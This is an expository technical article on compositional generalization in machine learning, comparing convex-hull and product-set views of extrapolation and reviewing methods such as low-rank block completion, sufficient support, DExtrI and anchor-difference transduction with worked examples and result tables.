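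Length raises the same question in Fu and Liu's experiments. They fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on SCAN, a benchmark where the model translates commands into sequences of actions. In one test, "turn left" appears in new combinations, and in another, the commands require longer sequences than those in training. Their definition puts both tests in the same category, because all the primitives and rules are familiar. But the Llama model's accuracy fell from 69% on the first test to 12% on the second, and the Qwen model's fell from 78% to 18%. If length is one of the factors in the product, the longer commands have a new value for it and are outside the product set.

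A similar problem arises when a picture contains three balls but every training picture has two. The third ball's position then has no marginal support, and Lachapelle and colleagues say their theory does not cover a varying number of objects.

### Relabelling and mixing

Once the factors are fixed, the product set is more stable than the hull. Renaming the values of one factor doesn't change which combinations belong to the product set, as long as no two values get the same name. Renumbering colours, or recording an object's kinetic energy instead of its speed, can move a point into or out of the hull but not the product set. Lachapelle and colleagues rely on this stability because their method recovers the blocks only up to their order and a reversible transformation within each block, neither of which changes which points are recombinations.

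Transformations that mix factors do change the product of component ranges. Suppose we describe each picture in the L layout by the sum and difference of its two heights, which together determine both heights. In training, the sum runs from 0 to 1.5 and the difference from −1 to 1. The point (0.8, 0.8) now contains a new component, because its sum of 1.6 never occurred in training. The point (0.7, 0.7) is still a recombination, because its sum of 1.4 and difference of 0 both occurred. The new product set also contains a sum of 1.4 with a difference of 1, which gives heights of 1.2 and 0.2 and puts the first ball above the top of the picture.

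Suppose we describe each picture by its colour and by how many of the properties "blue" and "square" it has. The red circle has none, the red square and the blue circle have one each, and the blue square has two, a value that never occurs in training. This description distinguishes the four pictures as well as colour and shape do, but under it the blue square is extrapolation even by the standard of familiar components.

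One reply is that colour and shape are the real factors and the count is artificial. Wiedemer et al. and Lachapelle et al. both make a version of this reply by treating the factors as part of the process that generates the data. In the sprite pictures, a program draws each sprite separately and then overlays the results, so changing one sprite doesn't affect how the other is drawn. The sum and difference of two balls' heights lack this property, because changing the sum while keeping the difference fixed moves both balls.

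This is a reasonable criterion, but it needs care. Wiedemer and colleagues call a function f compositional if one can write it as

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), ..., φ_K(z_K)),

where each φ_k processes one component and C combines the results. As they point out, every function has a trivial form of this kind. Let each φ_k return its input unchanged, and let C be f itself. A picture classifier with pixels as factors is an example. Each pixel contributes only its own value, and C does all the work of recognizing the object, so knowing every component tells us nothing about the answer. The factors are useful only if C is simple or already known.

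There is no obvious best level of detail for a partition into components. Lachapelle and colleagues describe a trade-off for their additive models, in which a finer partition gives a stronger guarantee about what the model recovers, but fewer functions fit it. A finer partition also makes the product set larger, so it covers more combinations but requires stronger assumptions. They leave open whether a model could learn the right partition from data.

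### Combinations that cannot occur

Even with sensible factors, the product set can contain impossible combinations, like the cholesterol levels in Ash and colleagues' example. Kong and colleagues (2026) give another example from written arithmetic. When adding 58 and 67, the units sum to 15, so one must write 5 and carry 1, and any other pair of digit and carry is wrong.

Suppose the components of a column in the addition of two numbers are its total, the written digit and the carry to the next column. The total ranges from 0 to 19 (two nines and an incoming carry), the digit has ten possible values and the carry has two. The product set has 400 combinations, but only 20 are correct. Training a model on those 20 covers every valid combination, yet the other 380 also consist of familiar components.

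Lachapelle and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the whole Cartesian-product extension lies within a set of reasonable values. This assumption holds only when every combination is valid, so it doesn't help anyone find the valid ones.

The extension can cause trouble even when the combinations in it are possible. In one example, the training pictures show two balls moving in a plane, but never with one ball hiding part of the other. Each ball can still appear anywhere, so the extension includes pictures where the balls overlap. A model that makes a separate image of each ball and adds the images together can't represent those pictures.

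The 2026 paper puts a third set between the training support and the product set:

training support ⊆ compositional space ⊆ product set.

The compositional space can leave out incompatible combinations, but this definition needs a further condition to determine which ones.

*Learning by Analogy* defines a compositional space for pictures. It assumes a layered process in which a description determines high-level concepts such as "peacock", these determine lower-level ones such as a beak and a colourful tail, and so on down to the picture. A new combination is in the compositional space if, for every variable in the process, the values its direct causes can take were also possible under some combination in training. The training combination can differ from variable to variable. For a peacock eating rice, pictures of a chicken eating rice can provide the interaction of beak and rice, and pictures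 of peacocks can provide the colourful tail.

How much of the product set this condition excludes depends on the process. If every variable has a single direct cause, the condition only requires each component to be familiar, so the whole product set qualifies. If some variable depends directly on all the factors, the complete combination must have occurred in training, so no new combination qualifies. Kong and colleagues conclude that processes with fewer direct causes per variable allow more recombination.

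The condition doesn't separate possible combinations from impossible ones. A peacock can swim, but if no training picture shows a bird in water, a picture of a swimming peacock may not meet the condition. Since the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, a model might still draw that picture correctly.

For reasoning, the 2026 paper similarly requires each step of a solution to fit its immediate context in a way that has occurred somewhere in training. This condition excludes the 380 wrong sums, because no correct solution contains them, but it can also exclude a valid step. Suppose a model has learned to substitute an expression immediately after deriving it, and has separately learned to reuse earlier results in additions. Substituting an earlier result into a later equation is correct algebra and uses both skills, but the condition excludes it if the training data never combine them.

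## When components interact

Suppose a rule gives the red circle a 2, the red square a 6 and the blue circle a 4.

| | circle | square |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | 2 | 6 |
| **blue** | 4 | ? |

If each colour and each shape adds a fixed amount, changing a circle to a square adds 4, so the blue square gets 8. If each multiplies by a fixed amount instead, the same change triples the number, so the blue square gets 12. Without an assumption about the rule, the blue square can get any number.

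An assumption about how colour and shape interact can settle which number is right, but calling the blue square interpolation or extrapolation can't, because its position relative to the data is the same in all three cases.

The answer 8 is right if the numbers follow an *additive function*, a sum of terms that each depend on one factor only. The missing value is then the sum of the two cells next to it minus the cell in the opposite corner, or 6 + 4 − 2. Call this calculation the corner rule. If the true value is 12, the corner rule is off by 4, which is the interaction. Other classes of functions allow interactions but limit their form, and some of these still determine the missing cell.

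### Tables of low rank

Multiplication uses one number for each colour and one for each shape. Richer interactions are possible if each colour and each shape has a list of r numbers, called an *embedding*, and the value of a combination is the inner product of the two lists. The smallest r that reproduces a table is its *rank*. Multiplication gives tables of rank one. Addition gives tables of rank two at most, because a + b is the inner product of (a, 1) and (1, b).

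Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023) study this class of functions in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, partly because practitioners already rely on it. Their example is CLIP, a model that uses inner products of embeddings to recognize classes of images it was not trained on.

Assuming rank two doesn't narrow down the missing number in the small table, because any number there gives a table of rank two or less. In a larger table, the same assumption can narrow down a missing number. Suppose that the blue square turns out to be 10, so the effects neither add nor multiply, and that the rule also covers triangles and the colour green.

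| | circle | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **blue** | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| **green** | 1 | 5 | ? |

In the red and blue rows, the triangle's number is the sum of the circle's and the square's. If the table has rank two, the green row is a weighted sum of the red and blue rows, so the same pattern holds there and the green triangle is 6. The corner rule applied to the red and green circles and triangles gives 7, and multiplication gives 4.

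The general version divides the rows and the columns into two groups each, which makes four blocks. The training data cover M₁₁, M₁₂ and M₂₁, and M₂₂ is missing. If the whole table has rank r and M₁₁ is an invertible r × r block, then

M₂₂ = M₂₁ M₁₁⁻¹ M₁₂.

To see why, let the rows of A₁ and A₂ be the embeddings of the two groups of colours, and the rows of B₁ and B₂ those of the two groups of shapes. Each block is then M_ij = A_i B_jᵀ, and

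M₂₁ M₁₁⁻¹ M₁₂ = A₂B₁ᵀ (A₁B₁ᵀ)⁻¹ A₁B₂ᵀ = A₂B₂ᵀ = M₂₂.

With rank one and single cells as blocks, the formula gives 4 × ½ × 6 = 12.

The formula fails if M₁₁ has a lower rank than the whole table. Suppose the blue row were 4, 12, 16, twice the red row. The green row is not a multiple of the red one, so the table has rank two whatever the green triangle's value is, and the assumption no longer determines that value.

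A block that is barely invertible is almost as bad. If the blue square gets 12.01 and the other cells are as in the table, the formula gives −396 for the green triangle. With the blue square at 12.02, the formula gives −196, so an error of 0.01 in one seen cell moves the prediction by 200.

Simchowitz and colleagues state the requirements for distributions instead of tables. Their coverage condition says that each of the three seen blocks must make up a reasonable share of the training data, while test cases may also come from the fourth. Another condition concerns the embeddings f(x) of one factor:

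E₂[f(x) f(x)ᵀ] ≤ κ E₁[f(x) f(x)ᵀ],

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over the two groups of values and κ is a constant. In every direction, the average squared size of the second group's embeddings can be at most κ times that of the first group's. The same must hold for the other factor. The table with the doubled row violates this condition, because green has an embedding with a direction that red and blue lack.

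Exact low rank is rare in real data, where the strength of successive directions usually fades gradually. Earlier results for tables with a missing block required either exact low rank or a sharp drop in strength. Simchowitz and colleagues allow the strength of the i-th direction to fade as slowly as C / i^(1+γ), for constants C and γ above zero. A model keeps only the r strongest directions. A small r leaves out part of the true function, while a large r includes weak directions, where small errors on the seen blocks can become large errors on the missing one, as in the example with 12.01.

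The paper proves that ordinary training on the seen blocks can make the test error small if γ is above 3 and no direction in the learned embeddings is too weak. A two-stage training procedure works for any γ above zero, without that condition on the embeddings. The paper adds that its conditions are too weak to guarantee anything about ordinary training in the worst case. So a model may fit the three seen blocks well and still get the fourth wrong, even though the assumptions determine it.

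The L layout has this block form, with heights up to 0.5 as the first group for each ball. If the output is the product of the two heights, the rank is one, and three seen points determine the output at (0.8, 0.8):

f(0.8, 0.4) × f(0.4, 0.8) / f(0.4, 0.4) = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64.

In the cross layout, the first group contains only the base value. With both bases at 0.5, the training data still determine a function of rank one, since 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.25 is also 0.64. With both bases at 0, the product is 0 at every training point, so the data fit a function that is 0 everywhere equally well. The two crosses have the same product set, and their hulls cover the same share of it. Recovery here depends on the output at the base point, which neither test measures.

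### When the way of combining is known

Another option is to assume that we know how components combine, but not what each one contributes. In the notation of Wiedemer and colleagues introduced earlier, the true function is C(φ₁(z₁), ..., φ_K(z_K)), where each φ_k processes one component, and the model uses the same C but has to learn the φ_k. For the small table, C could be addition, which gives 8 for the blue square, or multiplication, which gives 12. C could also take the larger of a colour number and a shape number. The red circle's 2 then means that neither red nor circle is above 2, so the red square's 6 must come from "square" and the blue circle's 4 from "blue", which gives 6 for the blue square.

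Knowing C is sometimes not enough to determine the unseen cell. Suppose C returns the larger number and all three seen cells are 6. Red and circle may both be 6, in which case blue and square could each be any number up to 6, and so could the value of the blue square.

Wiedemer and colleagues exclude this kind of hiding with a condition they call *sufficient support*. For every value of every component k, there must be a finite set of training points with that value such that

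rank Σ ∂C/∂φ_k = M,

where the sum runs over those points and M is the number of dimensions in the output of φ_k. In the sprite pictures, where each φ_k draws one sprite and C overlays the drawings, this means roughly that every pixel of each sprite must be visible in at least one training picture.

Their theorem says that a model that matches the true function on the training data also matches it on the test data if the training data have sufficient support and contain every component in the test. It also requires smooth functions and one starting point where the true and learned φ_k agree. The proof has three steps:

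1. By the chain rule, the effect of z_k on the output is ∂C/∂φ_k times ∂φ_k/∂z_k. The model matches the output, and sufficient support makes it possible to solve for the second factor, so the true and learned φ_k have the same derivatives.
2. Since they agree at the starting point and have the same derivatives, they agree everywhere.
3. Any new combination of familiar components gives C the same inputs in the model as in the true function, so the outputs are the same.

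The amount of training data needed depends on C. Suppose the two objects in each training picture are always at similar positions, so the data form a band around the diagonal of the product set. If C just adds the two drawings together, the band can be arbitrarily narrow, as long as each object can move a little while the other stays still.

Occlusion requires a wider band. If two equally wide bars slide along a line, one in front of the other, the middle of the rear bar is visible only when their centres are more than half a bar's width apart. If the band allows this in both directions, every part of the rear bar is visible in some picture, and the data determine the pictures for all pairs of positions. In a narrower band, the middle of the rear bar is never visible, and a model could give it any colour without making an error in training. In both cases, the hull test places every pair beyond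 the band outside the data, because a straight band is its own convex hull, while the product set includes all these pairs as familiar.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorem with networks that draw two sprites from five properties each: two coordinates, shape, size and colour. A monolithic network processes all ten properties together. A compositional network of about the same size draws each sprite separately and then combines the drawings with a fixed formula that lets one sprite hide the other. Each training set had 100,000 pictures. In the cross layout, the front sprite had two base forms instead of one, so that one form could reveal what the other hid.

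The table gives R² over all combinations, seen and unseen. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the average picture scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0.

| Training data | Network | R² over all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| random combinations | monolithic | 0.931 |
| random combinations | compositional | 0.957 |
| cross | monolithic | −0.500 |
| cross | compositional | 0.951 |
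| cross with some positions missing | compositional | 0.895 |
| wide diagonal band | compositional | 0.945 |
| narrow diagonal band | compositional | 0.589 |

The monolithic network scored 0.948 on new pictures from the cross, so it had learned what it was trained on. It was also capable of drawing the other combinations, since it scored 0.931 after training on random ones. Both networks were trained on the same cross, so any test based on position gives the same result for both. Yet only the compositional network succeeded, because it had the right way of combining sprites built in.

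When some positions were missing from the cross, the compositional network's errors were concentrated at exactly those positions, so the boundary of the product set did matter here. The narrow band contained every component, but some parts of the rear sprite were always hidden. Results for that band varied a lot between the five training runs (standard deviation 0.28).

Sufficient support isn't necessary, though. In another version, each sprite's drawing included a transparency value for every pixel. No training data can provide sufficient support for this version, because changing the colour of a fully transparent pixel doesn't change the picture. The network still scored 0.979, better than any in the table.

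The experiment favoured the compositional network by giving it the true properties of each sprite and a suitable C. A model that sees only pictures has to find the objects itself. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues study this problem in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*. They consider autoencoders in which an encoder gives each object its own code and a decoder redraws the picture from the codes.

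If the decoder draws each object separately and adds the drawings, it can also draw unseen combinations, provided the autoencoder has learned a separate code for each object. The encoder may still fail on pictures of those combinations, because ordinary training never includes them. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues therefore add a training goal. They shuffle the object codes from two training pictures, have the decoder draw the result, and penalize the encoder if it doesn't recover the shuffled codes. They prove that, with this addition, the whole autoencoder handles new combinations if each pixel depends on at most one object and the training region is convex. A straight diagonal band is convex, but the L and the cross are not, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

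### Interactions through a weighted sum

The cross layout provides no direct evidence of interactions. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) nevertheless presents a method, DExtrI, that relies on random variation in the outputs to learn them from such data.

Suppose a function depends only on the sum of two factors, y = g(x₁ + x₂), and the training data form a cross, with each factor varying from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 0. The sum then also stays between 0 and 1. At (0.8, 0.8), both components are familiar, but the sum is 1.6, and no training example includes g at that value. The additive function g(x₁) + g(x₂) − g(0) equals g(x₁ + x₂) on the whole cross, so both fit the training data equally well. This problem remains if the outputs are g plus noise.

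It can change if the noise is inside the function, as in y = g(x₁ + x₂ + η). The argument of g then varies even when x₁ and x₂ don't. At (1, 0), for example, it is 1.6 when η is 0.6. Nobody observes η, but if g is increasing, a larger η gives a larger output, so ranking the outputs at a point also ranks their noise values.

Suppose that g is the exponential function and η is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. At (1, 0), about 97.7% of the outputs are below e^1.6, or 4.95, the output when η is two standard deviations above its mean. The median output at (0.8, 0.8) is also e^1.6. Extreme outputs at a seen point therefore give information about typical outputs at an unseen one. The data also show the scale of the noise. The median at (0.3, 0) equals the 84th percentile at (0, 0), so one standard deviation of noise has the same effect as raising x₁ by 0.3.

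The full model is

y = Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ g_k(β_k · x + h_k(ε)).

The first sum is additive, with one term for each factor. In the second, each g_k takes a weighted sum of the factors, with weights β_k, plus a transformation of a single normal noise variable ε. Šola and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, the distribution of outputs on the cross determines the distribution everywhere in the product set. The interaction part must increase with ε, the transformed noise must be unbounded, and the g_k must belong to a family built from exponentials and polynomials but can't be plain polynomials. The product x₁x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½x₁² − ½x₂² illustrates the last restriction, because it is a polynomial interaction plus additive terms but is always 0 on this cross, so outputs there can't reveal it.

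The noise alone doesn't establish that there is an interaction. In the example, the function

e^(x₁+η) + e^(x₂+η) − e^η

has exactly the same distribution on the cross as e^(x₁+x₂+η). Its median at (0.8, 0.8), however, is 2e^0.8 − 1, or about 3.45, instead of 4.95. DExtrI's theory excludes it by assuming that noise enters only through terms that involve at least two factors. This may be reasonable in some applications, but it is an assumption about how factors and noise combine, and data from the cross can't test it against this alternative.

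Šola and colleagues tested the method on two collections of drug experiments. They trained the models on cells treated with one drug at a time, then used them to predict cell survival under drug combinations. The O'Neil data have 11,856 single-drug measurements for 38 drugs and 358,560 combination measurements. The ALMANAC data have about 1.4 million single-drug measurements for 101 drugs and 2.0 million combination measurements. The table shows mean squared errors on the combinations, with outcomes scaled to have a variance of 1 in the training data. Engression is an earlier method that also puts noise inside the function.

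| Data | DExtrI | additive network | engression | ordinary network | linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil | 1.045 | 1.675 | 1.477 | 2.519 | 1.759 |
| ALMANAC | 0.820 | 0.731 | 0.863 | 0.807 | 0.869 |

DExtrI was clearly the best on O'Neil, but on ALMANAC the additive network did better, as did an ordinary network by a small margin. The ALMANAC drugs may still interact, but DExtrI's estimates of the interactions didn't improve its predictions there. The layout was the same in both collections, so nobody could have used it to choose between the methods. The errors are also large. Even on O'Neil, DExtrI's typical error was about one standard deviation of the training outcomes.

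A second test concerned hyperparameters, the settings a user chooses before training a network. For each of eight classification tasks, the models were trained on 39 results in which one of five settings varied while the others stayed at their midpoints. They then predicted the error rate when all five varied together. Every test point was outside the convex hull of the training points. DExtrI had the lowest average error on seven tasks, though it barely beat engression on one of them (1.302 against 1.304). On the eighth task it did worse than all four alternatives. Šola and colleagues attribute this to an unusually flat response, which leaves little interaction to model.

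DExtrI was also tested on six datasets, including measurements from a power plant, in which the training points were only near the axes. It had the lowest average error in all 18 comparisons, which covered three training-set sizes for each dataset. This problem is easier than the strict cross because some of the training points have small departures on several factors at once.

DExtrI's success doesn't confirm its theorem in detail, because the implemented networks don't enforce all of the theorem's assumptions. The experiments also usually used only one interaction term, since adding more rarely helped.

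### General conditions

Low rank, a known C and noise inside a weighted sum are assumptions for particular kinds of problems. *A General Theory for Compositional Generalization* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method without such assumptions does well on all problems. It describes each problem by a composition rule, which specifies how the data change when one combination of components replaces another. If two methods fit the seen combinations perfectly and choose from equally many functions, their chances of learning the right rule add up to the same total over all possible rules.

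If the missing number in the small table can be any whole number from 1 to 100 and every possibility counts equally, a method that answers 8 and a method that answers 12 are each right in one case out of a hundred. The theorem doesn't imply that the two methods are equally good in practice, where some rules are much more common than others.

Fu and colleagues also show that a problem is solvable if the factors have independent effects, every component occurs in training, and the effect of each change of component can be recovered from the seen data. They call effects independent if each change of component has its own transformation and the order of the transformations doesn't matter.

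They say the remaining problems have a "generative effect" and give multiplication as an example, because changing b₁ to b₂ adds a(b₂ − b₁) to the product ab₁, an amount that depends on a. But the same change also multiplies the product by b₂/b₁, which doesn't depend on a. Multiplication therefore seems to fit the definition of independent effects just as well as addition does.

In the small table, changing a circle to a square can therefore mean adding 4 or tripling, and both count as independent effects. The seen cells show the change only once, from 2 to 6, which fits either description. The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that we can recover the transformation from the data, since this assumption determines whether the unseen cell is 8 or 12.

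They also bound the test error by a quantity that measures how much the learned function depends on the composition rule once the distribution of seen combinations is fixed. This bound is hard to use because, on the usual definition, the quantity should be zero for every method that trains only on seen combinations, including methods that fail. Such methods get no other information about the rule.

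*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) goes further and gives a condition meant to be both necessary and sufficient for compositional generalization. Li treats a task as a series of steps, each of which turns some inputs into an output, and considers tasks where every step in a test case receives inputs that it also received in some training case. A model meets the condition if its steps are arranged in the same way as the task's and its intermediate values on the training data correspond one to one with the true ones.

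Li's example has three binary inputs. The output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, which makes it a small version of the parity problem that Marcus cited as a failure within the training space. One way to compute it is to check whether x₁ and x₂ differ, then whether that result differs from x₃. Training leaves out two of the eight inputs, 100 and 110, but the other six still cover every possible input to each step. A model that has learned each step correctly therefore has nothing new to do at test time.

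A network with this two-step structure, trained with a penalty that removes redundant information from the intermediate value, got both test cases right in all 25 runs. An ordinary network got both wrong every time. Its consistent failure is less surprising given that changing any single digit changes the answer. The seen inputs most similar to 100 are 000 and 101, and both have the opposite output.

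The two-step network also failed completely without the penalty. It failed even with the penalty when Li removed 001 and 011 from the training data. The four remaining examples also fit the simpler rule that the output equals x₂, which gives the wrong answer for both test cases. Under the true rule, the training data still covered every possible input to each step, but it no longer forced the network to compute the right intermediate value.

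The claim that the condition is necessary is weaker than it sounds, because Li assumes that a model can provably handle new combinations only if each of its steps has had the same inputs in training, "or an equivalent condition holds". Given this assumption, the proof compares the model with itself, and a model that gets everything right is of course aligned with itself. Li checked the proof with software, which rules out mistakes in the deduction but doesn't support the assumption.

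Addition shows why the extra clause is needed. To get 8 for the blue square, a model adds the term for blue to the term for square, a step that has never received that pair of inputs. The prediction is justified only because we assume that the step is addition. In the parity example, the steps could be any functions, as long as the network has learned them correctly on the inputs they received in training. There we assume the arrangement of the steps, and the ordinary network shows what can happen without that arrangement.

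## How a change of coordinates turns extrapolation into recombination

Recombination needs at least two factors, and a change of coordinates can supply them even when the input is a single number. Suppose the training inputs cover the range from 0 to 1 and the query is 1.5. Both the hull test and the product set put this query outside the data, but it can also be described with two factors, each of which has a familiar value. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) bases a prediction method on this change of coordinates.

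### Anchors and differences

The method writes each input x as

x = x′ + Δ,

where x′ is a training input, called the *anchor*, and Δ is the difference between x and the anchor. It works as follows:

1. Pair up the training inputs. In each pair, one input is the anchor x′ and the other is x.
2. Train a function of two arguments, F(Δ, x′), to predict the output at x.
3. Given a query, look for an anchor whose difference from the query is close to a difference between two training inputs.
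4. Apply F to that difference and that anchor.

If the training inputs run from 0 to 1, the differences between them run from −1 to 1. The query 1.5 can be written as an anchor of 0.75 plus a difference of 0.75. The anchor is a training input, and the difference occurs between training inputs such as 0.1 and 0.85. The two never occur together, because that would require a training input at 1.5. The query is now a recombination, because it lies in the product set of training anchors and differences. It is still outside the convex hull of the training pairs, since the anchor and difference add up to at most 1 in every training pair, and therefore in every average of training pairs.

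Rewriting the query determines its output only if the form of F is restricted. Netanyahu and colleagues therefore require F to be the inner product of two embeddings, one computed from the difference and one from the anchor. This is the low-rank assumption behind block completion, with differences as the rows of the table and anchors as the columns.

How restrictive this is depends on the function:

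| Function | Written with an anchor and a difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| eˣ | e^x′ · e^Δ | 1 |
| sin x | sin x′ cos Δ + cos x′ sin Δ | 2 |
| x² | x′² + 2x′Δ + Δ² | 3 |
| polynomial of degree p | one term for each power of Δ from 0 to p | p + 1 |

For eˣ, two training outputs are enough to predict the value at 1.5. The output is 1 at 0 and 2.117 at 0.75, so adding the difference 0.75 to the anchor 0 multiplies the output by 2.117. With rank one, adding the same difference to the anchor 0.75 multiplies the output by the same factor, which gives 2.117² = 4.48, the correct value of e^1.5. For the sine, block completion with two anchors and two differences uses the outputs at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and gives the correct value of sin(1.5), 0.9975.

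Many functions have no exact finite rank in this description. A triangle wave is one example, because it has corners and finite sums of sine waves are smooth. But a constant plus a single sine wave accounts for about 98.6% of its variance, so a low rank can still be a good approximation.

### How far the method reaches

Anchors and differences both go up to only 1, so no query above 2 can have a familiar anchor and a familiar difference. The same reasoning rules out queries below −1. Beyond these limits, the network that embeds the differences would receive values absent from its training data, and the low-rank assumption doesn't determine what it should return for them.

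There is also less evidence near the limit. The query 1.9 can be written as 1 + 0.9, but training contains a difference of 0.9 only for anchors between 0 and 0.1. These anchors are enough for a function of rank one, but at higher ranks block completion has to compare several anchors, and anchors this close together give nearly the same information.

Netanyahu and colleagues observed the limit in an experiment with a repeating pattern that grows taller with each period. The predictions were accurate beyond the training range for a distance about equal to the width of that range.

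### The error bound

The paper proves a bound on the error for unseen pairs under three assumptions.

- **Coverage.** Two groups of anchors and two groups of differences form four blocks of pairs. As in the coverage condition of Simchowitz and colleagues, only three of them need to occur in training. A constant κ measures how thin the coverage is.
- **Low rank.** The true F is an inner product of embeddings with p numbers each, and the model uses embeddings of the same size.
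- **No missing directions.** In the block that combines the first group of anchors with the first group of differences, both embeddings vary in all p directions. For each embedding, take the average squared size in its weakest direction. The product of these two averages is σ².

If the mean squared error on the training pairs, R_train, is at most σ²/(4κ), then

R_test ≤ κ² (1 + 64 M⁴/σ⁴) · R_train,

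where M² is the largest average squared output in any of the four blocks.

The factor in front of R_train can be very large. Suppose the function is eˣ, the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two groups are 0 to 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.75 for both anchors and differences. The unseen block then contains the queries from 1 to 1.5. Here κ is 16 and M⁴/σ⁴ is e⁴, or about 55, so the factor is about 900,000. A training error of one millionth guarantees only that the test error is below 0.9. By this bound, a good enough fit to the training pairs ensures a good prediction, but the bound doesn't establish whether a trained network will fit them that well.

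### Experiments with the method

In most of the one-variable tests, the training inputs ran from 20 to 40 and the test inputs from 10 to 20 and from 40 to 50. The method accurately continued both periodic functions and the pattern that grows with each period. Ordinary networks failed on all of these functions, and a network with a built-in shift symmetry failed on the growing pattern.

It did much worse on a polynomial of degree 8, with training inputs from −1 to 1 and test inputs as far out as ±1.6. The polynomial has rank 9, so exact training data would determine the test outputs, but small errors grow quickly outside the training range. Another polynomial of degree 8 can stay within 0.001 of the true one from −1 to 1 and still be off by 2.2 at 1.6, where the true value is about 2.6.

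The larger experiments used simulated robots and objects. The table shows the average errors of three neural networks, one per column, under conditions outside the training range. The last two networks both receive an anchor and a difference, but only the last combines them through an inner product.

| Task | New in the test | Ordinary network | Anchor and difference, no inner product | Anchor and difference, inner product |
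|---|---|---|---|---|
| find where to grasp an object | rotation, position and size | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
| reach a target | target position | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| push an object to a target | target position | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| strike a ball with a slider | mass of the ball | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| move a ball with a robot hand | target position | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

The middle column separates the effect of the change of coordinates from that of the assumption about structure. The change of coordinates alone brought little or no improvement, except on the pushing task. Turning a query into a recombination helped mostly when the model also had a suitable restriction on how the two parts combine.

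The advantage wasn't universal. A linear model did as well as the full method on the reaching task. When every model had an extra input layer of sine functions, the ordinary network did better than the full method on the slider task (0.151 against 0.256), and the two were close on the robot hand (0.398 against 0.365).

The choice of pairs also mattered. For the grasping task, each training pair consisted of two objects of the same kind, such as two mugs. In a separate comparison, this gave an error of 0.027, while pairing all objects with each other gave 0.068. The difference between a mug and a teapot probably has no simple relation to the difference between their grasping points. A version that learned which objects to pair, from 600 labelled examples, reached 0.024.

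### From inputs to tasks

*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to whole tasks, where a task is a function that the model has to predict from a few examples. The anchor is a task from the training set, and the difference becomes a transformation from the anchor to the new task. The paper's method, the Relational Task Extrapolator (RTE), learns from pairs of training tasks how such transformations change the outputs. For a new task, it uses the few examples to choose an anchor and a transformation.

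One experiment uses quadratic functions ax² + bx + c, where the coefficient a is between 0.5 and 2.5 in training and between 2.5 and 3.5 in the test. RTE had a mean squared error of 733, compared with about 118,000 for a network that received the true values of a, b and c. On a sine wave added to a rising line, with steeper lines in the test, the errors were 0.051 for RTE and 0.25 for the other network. The relative gain was smallest for exponential functions, where the errors were 0.80 and 1.11.

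Ousherovitch and Wang also tested a version that received the correct anchor and the exact shift in parameters. They intended it as an upper limit on performance, but RTE beat it on four of the five families of functions. The errors must therefore depend on more than how well RTE chooses the anchor and the shift.

When a task is too far away to reach with one familiar shift, RTE divides the shift into smaller steps and uses each predicted function as the anchor for the next step, but the errors accumulate. For cubic functions, the error was 1.53 after one step, 4.83 after three and 32.3 after four. The ordinary network did worse at the three-step and four-step distances, with errors of 25.7 and 108.6.

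The paper also fine-tunes language models with about 7 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. One test uses a version of the parity problem in which only a hidden subset of the eight bits counts. The subsets had two to five bits in training and six in testing. A six-bit task can be described as a five-bit anchor plus one extra bit. If −1 stands for odd and 1 for even, the six-bit answer is the anchor's answer multiplied by −1 or 1, depending on the extra bit, so the rule has rank one.

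RTE got 66.1% right and ordinary fine-tuning got 52.9%; guessing gives 50%. With the correct anchor and bit, RTE got everything right, so its errors came from choosing the wrong anchor or bit. The prompts named the operation that combines the anchor's answer with the extra bit, so the model didn't have to infer it.

Another test uses pairs of string operations, such as reversing a word and then removing its vowels. The model saw all 33 operations in training but not the pairs in the test, so this is recombination without a change of coordinates. RTE's accuracy was 45.3%, compared with 19.8% for direct prediction from examples and 30.2% for step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote over 16 answers. RTE was given the correct decomposition of every training task, which is often unavailable in practice. With a quarter of those decompositions, it reached 41.7%.

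The paper's theory is weaker than its experiments. Ousherovitch and Wang adapt the 2023 bound, but replace its coverage assumption by requiring that test cases lie in the product set of familiar anchors and transformations. That requirement is too weak. Suppose anchor A appears in training only with transformation 1, where the output is 2, and anchor B only with transformation 2, where the output is 10. Anchor A with transformation 2 is then in the product set, but even a rank-one rule allows any output for it. The 2023 bound avoids this problem by requiring three seen blocks.

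### Learning which anchor to use

Robots that imitate demonstrations can also face situations with several correct actions. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, averaging their actions steers the robot into it. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines anchors and differences with flow matching, which generates varied outputs by moving random noise along a learned velocity field. The velocity is the inner product of two embeddings, one for the anchor and one for the difference.

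Pixel-by-pixel differences between camera images are a poor guide to how a robot should change its movement. Jung and colleagues instead compute differences between the features a pretrained vision network extracts, together with differences in the robot's position and the goal. A second network learns to choose anchors for which the inner-product model predicts well.

In simulation, the method reached unseen goals in 79% of trials across seven settings, compared with 58% for the 2023 method and 30% for ordinary flow matching. In two tasks on real robots, the rates were 50%, 39% and 18%, respectively.

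The choice of description made a large difference. With the vision network fixed in advance, success on unseen goals was 76%, but it fell to 45% when the vision network was trained from scratch with the rest of the model. Learned anchors gave 81%, compared with 66% for random ones. Success was similar at all the ranks tested.

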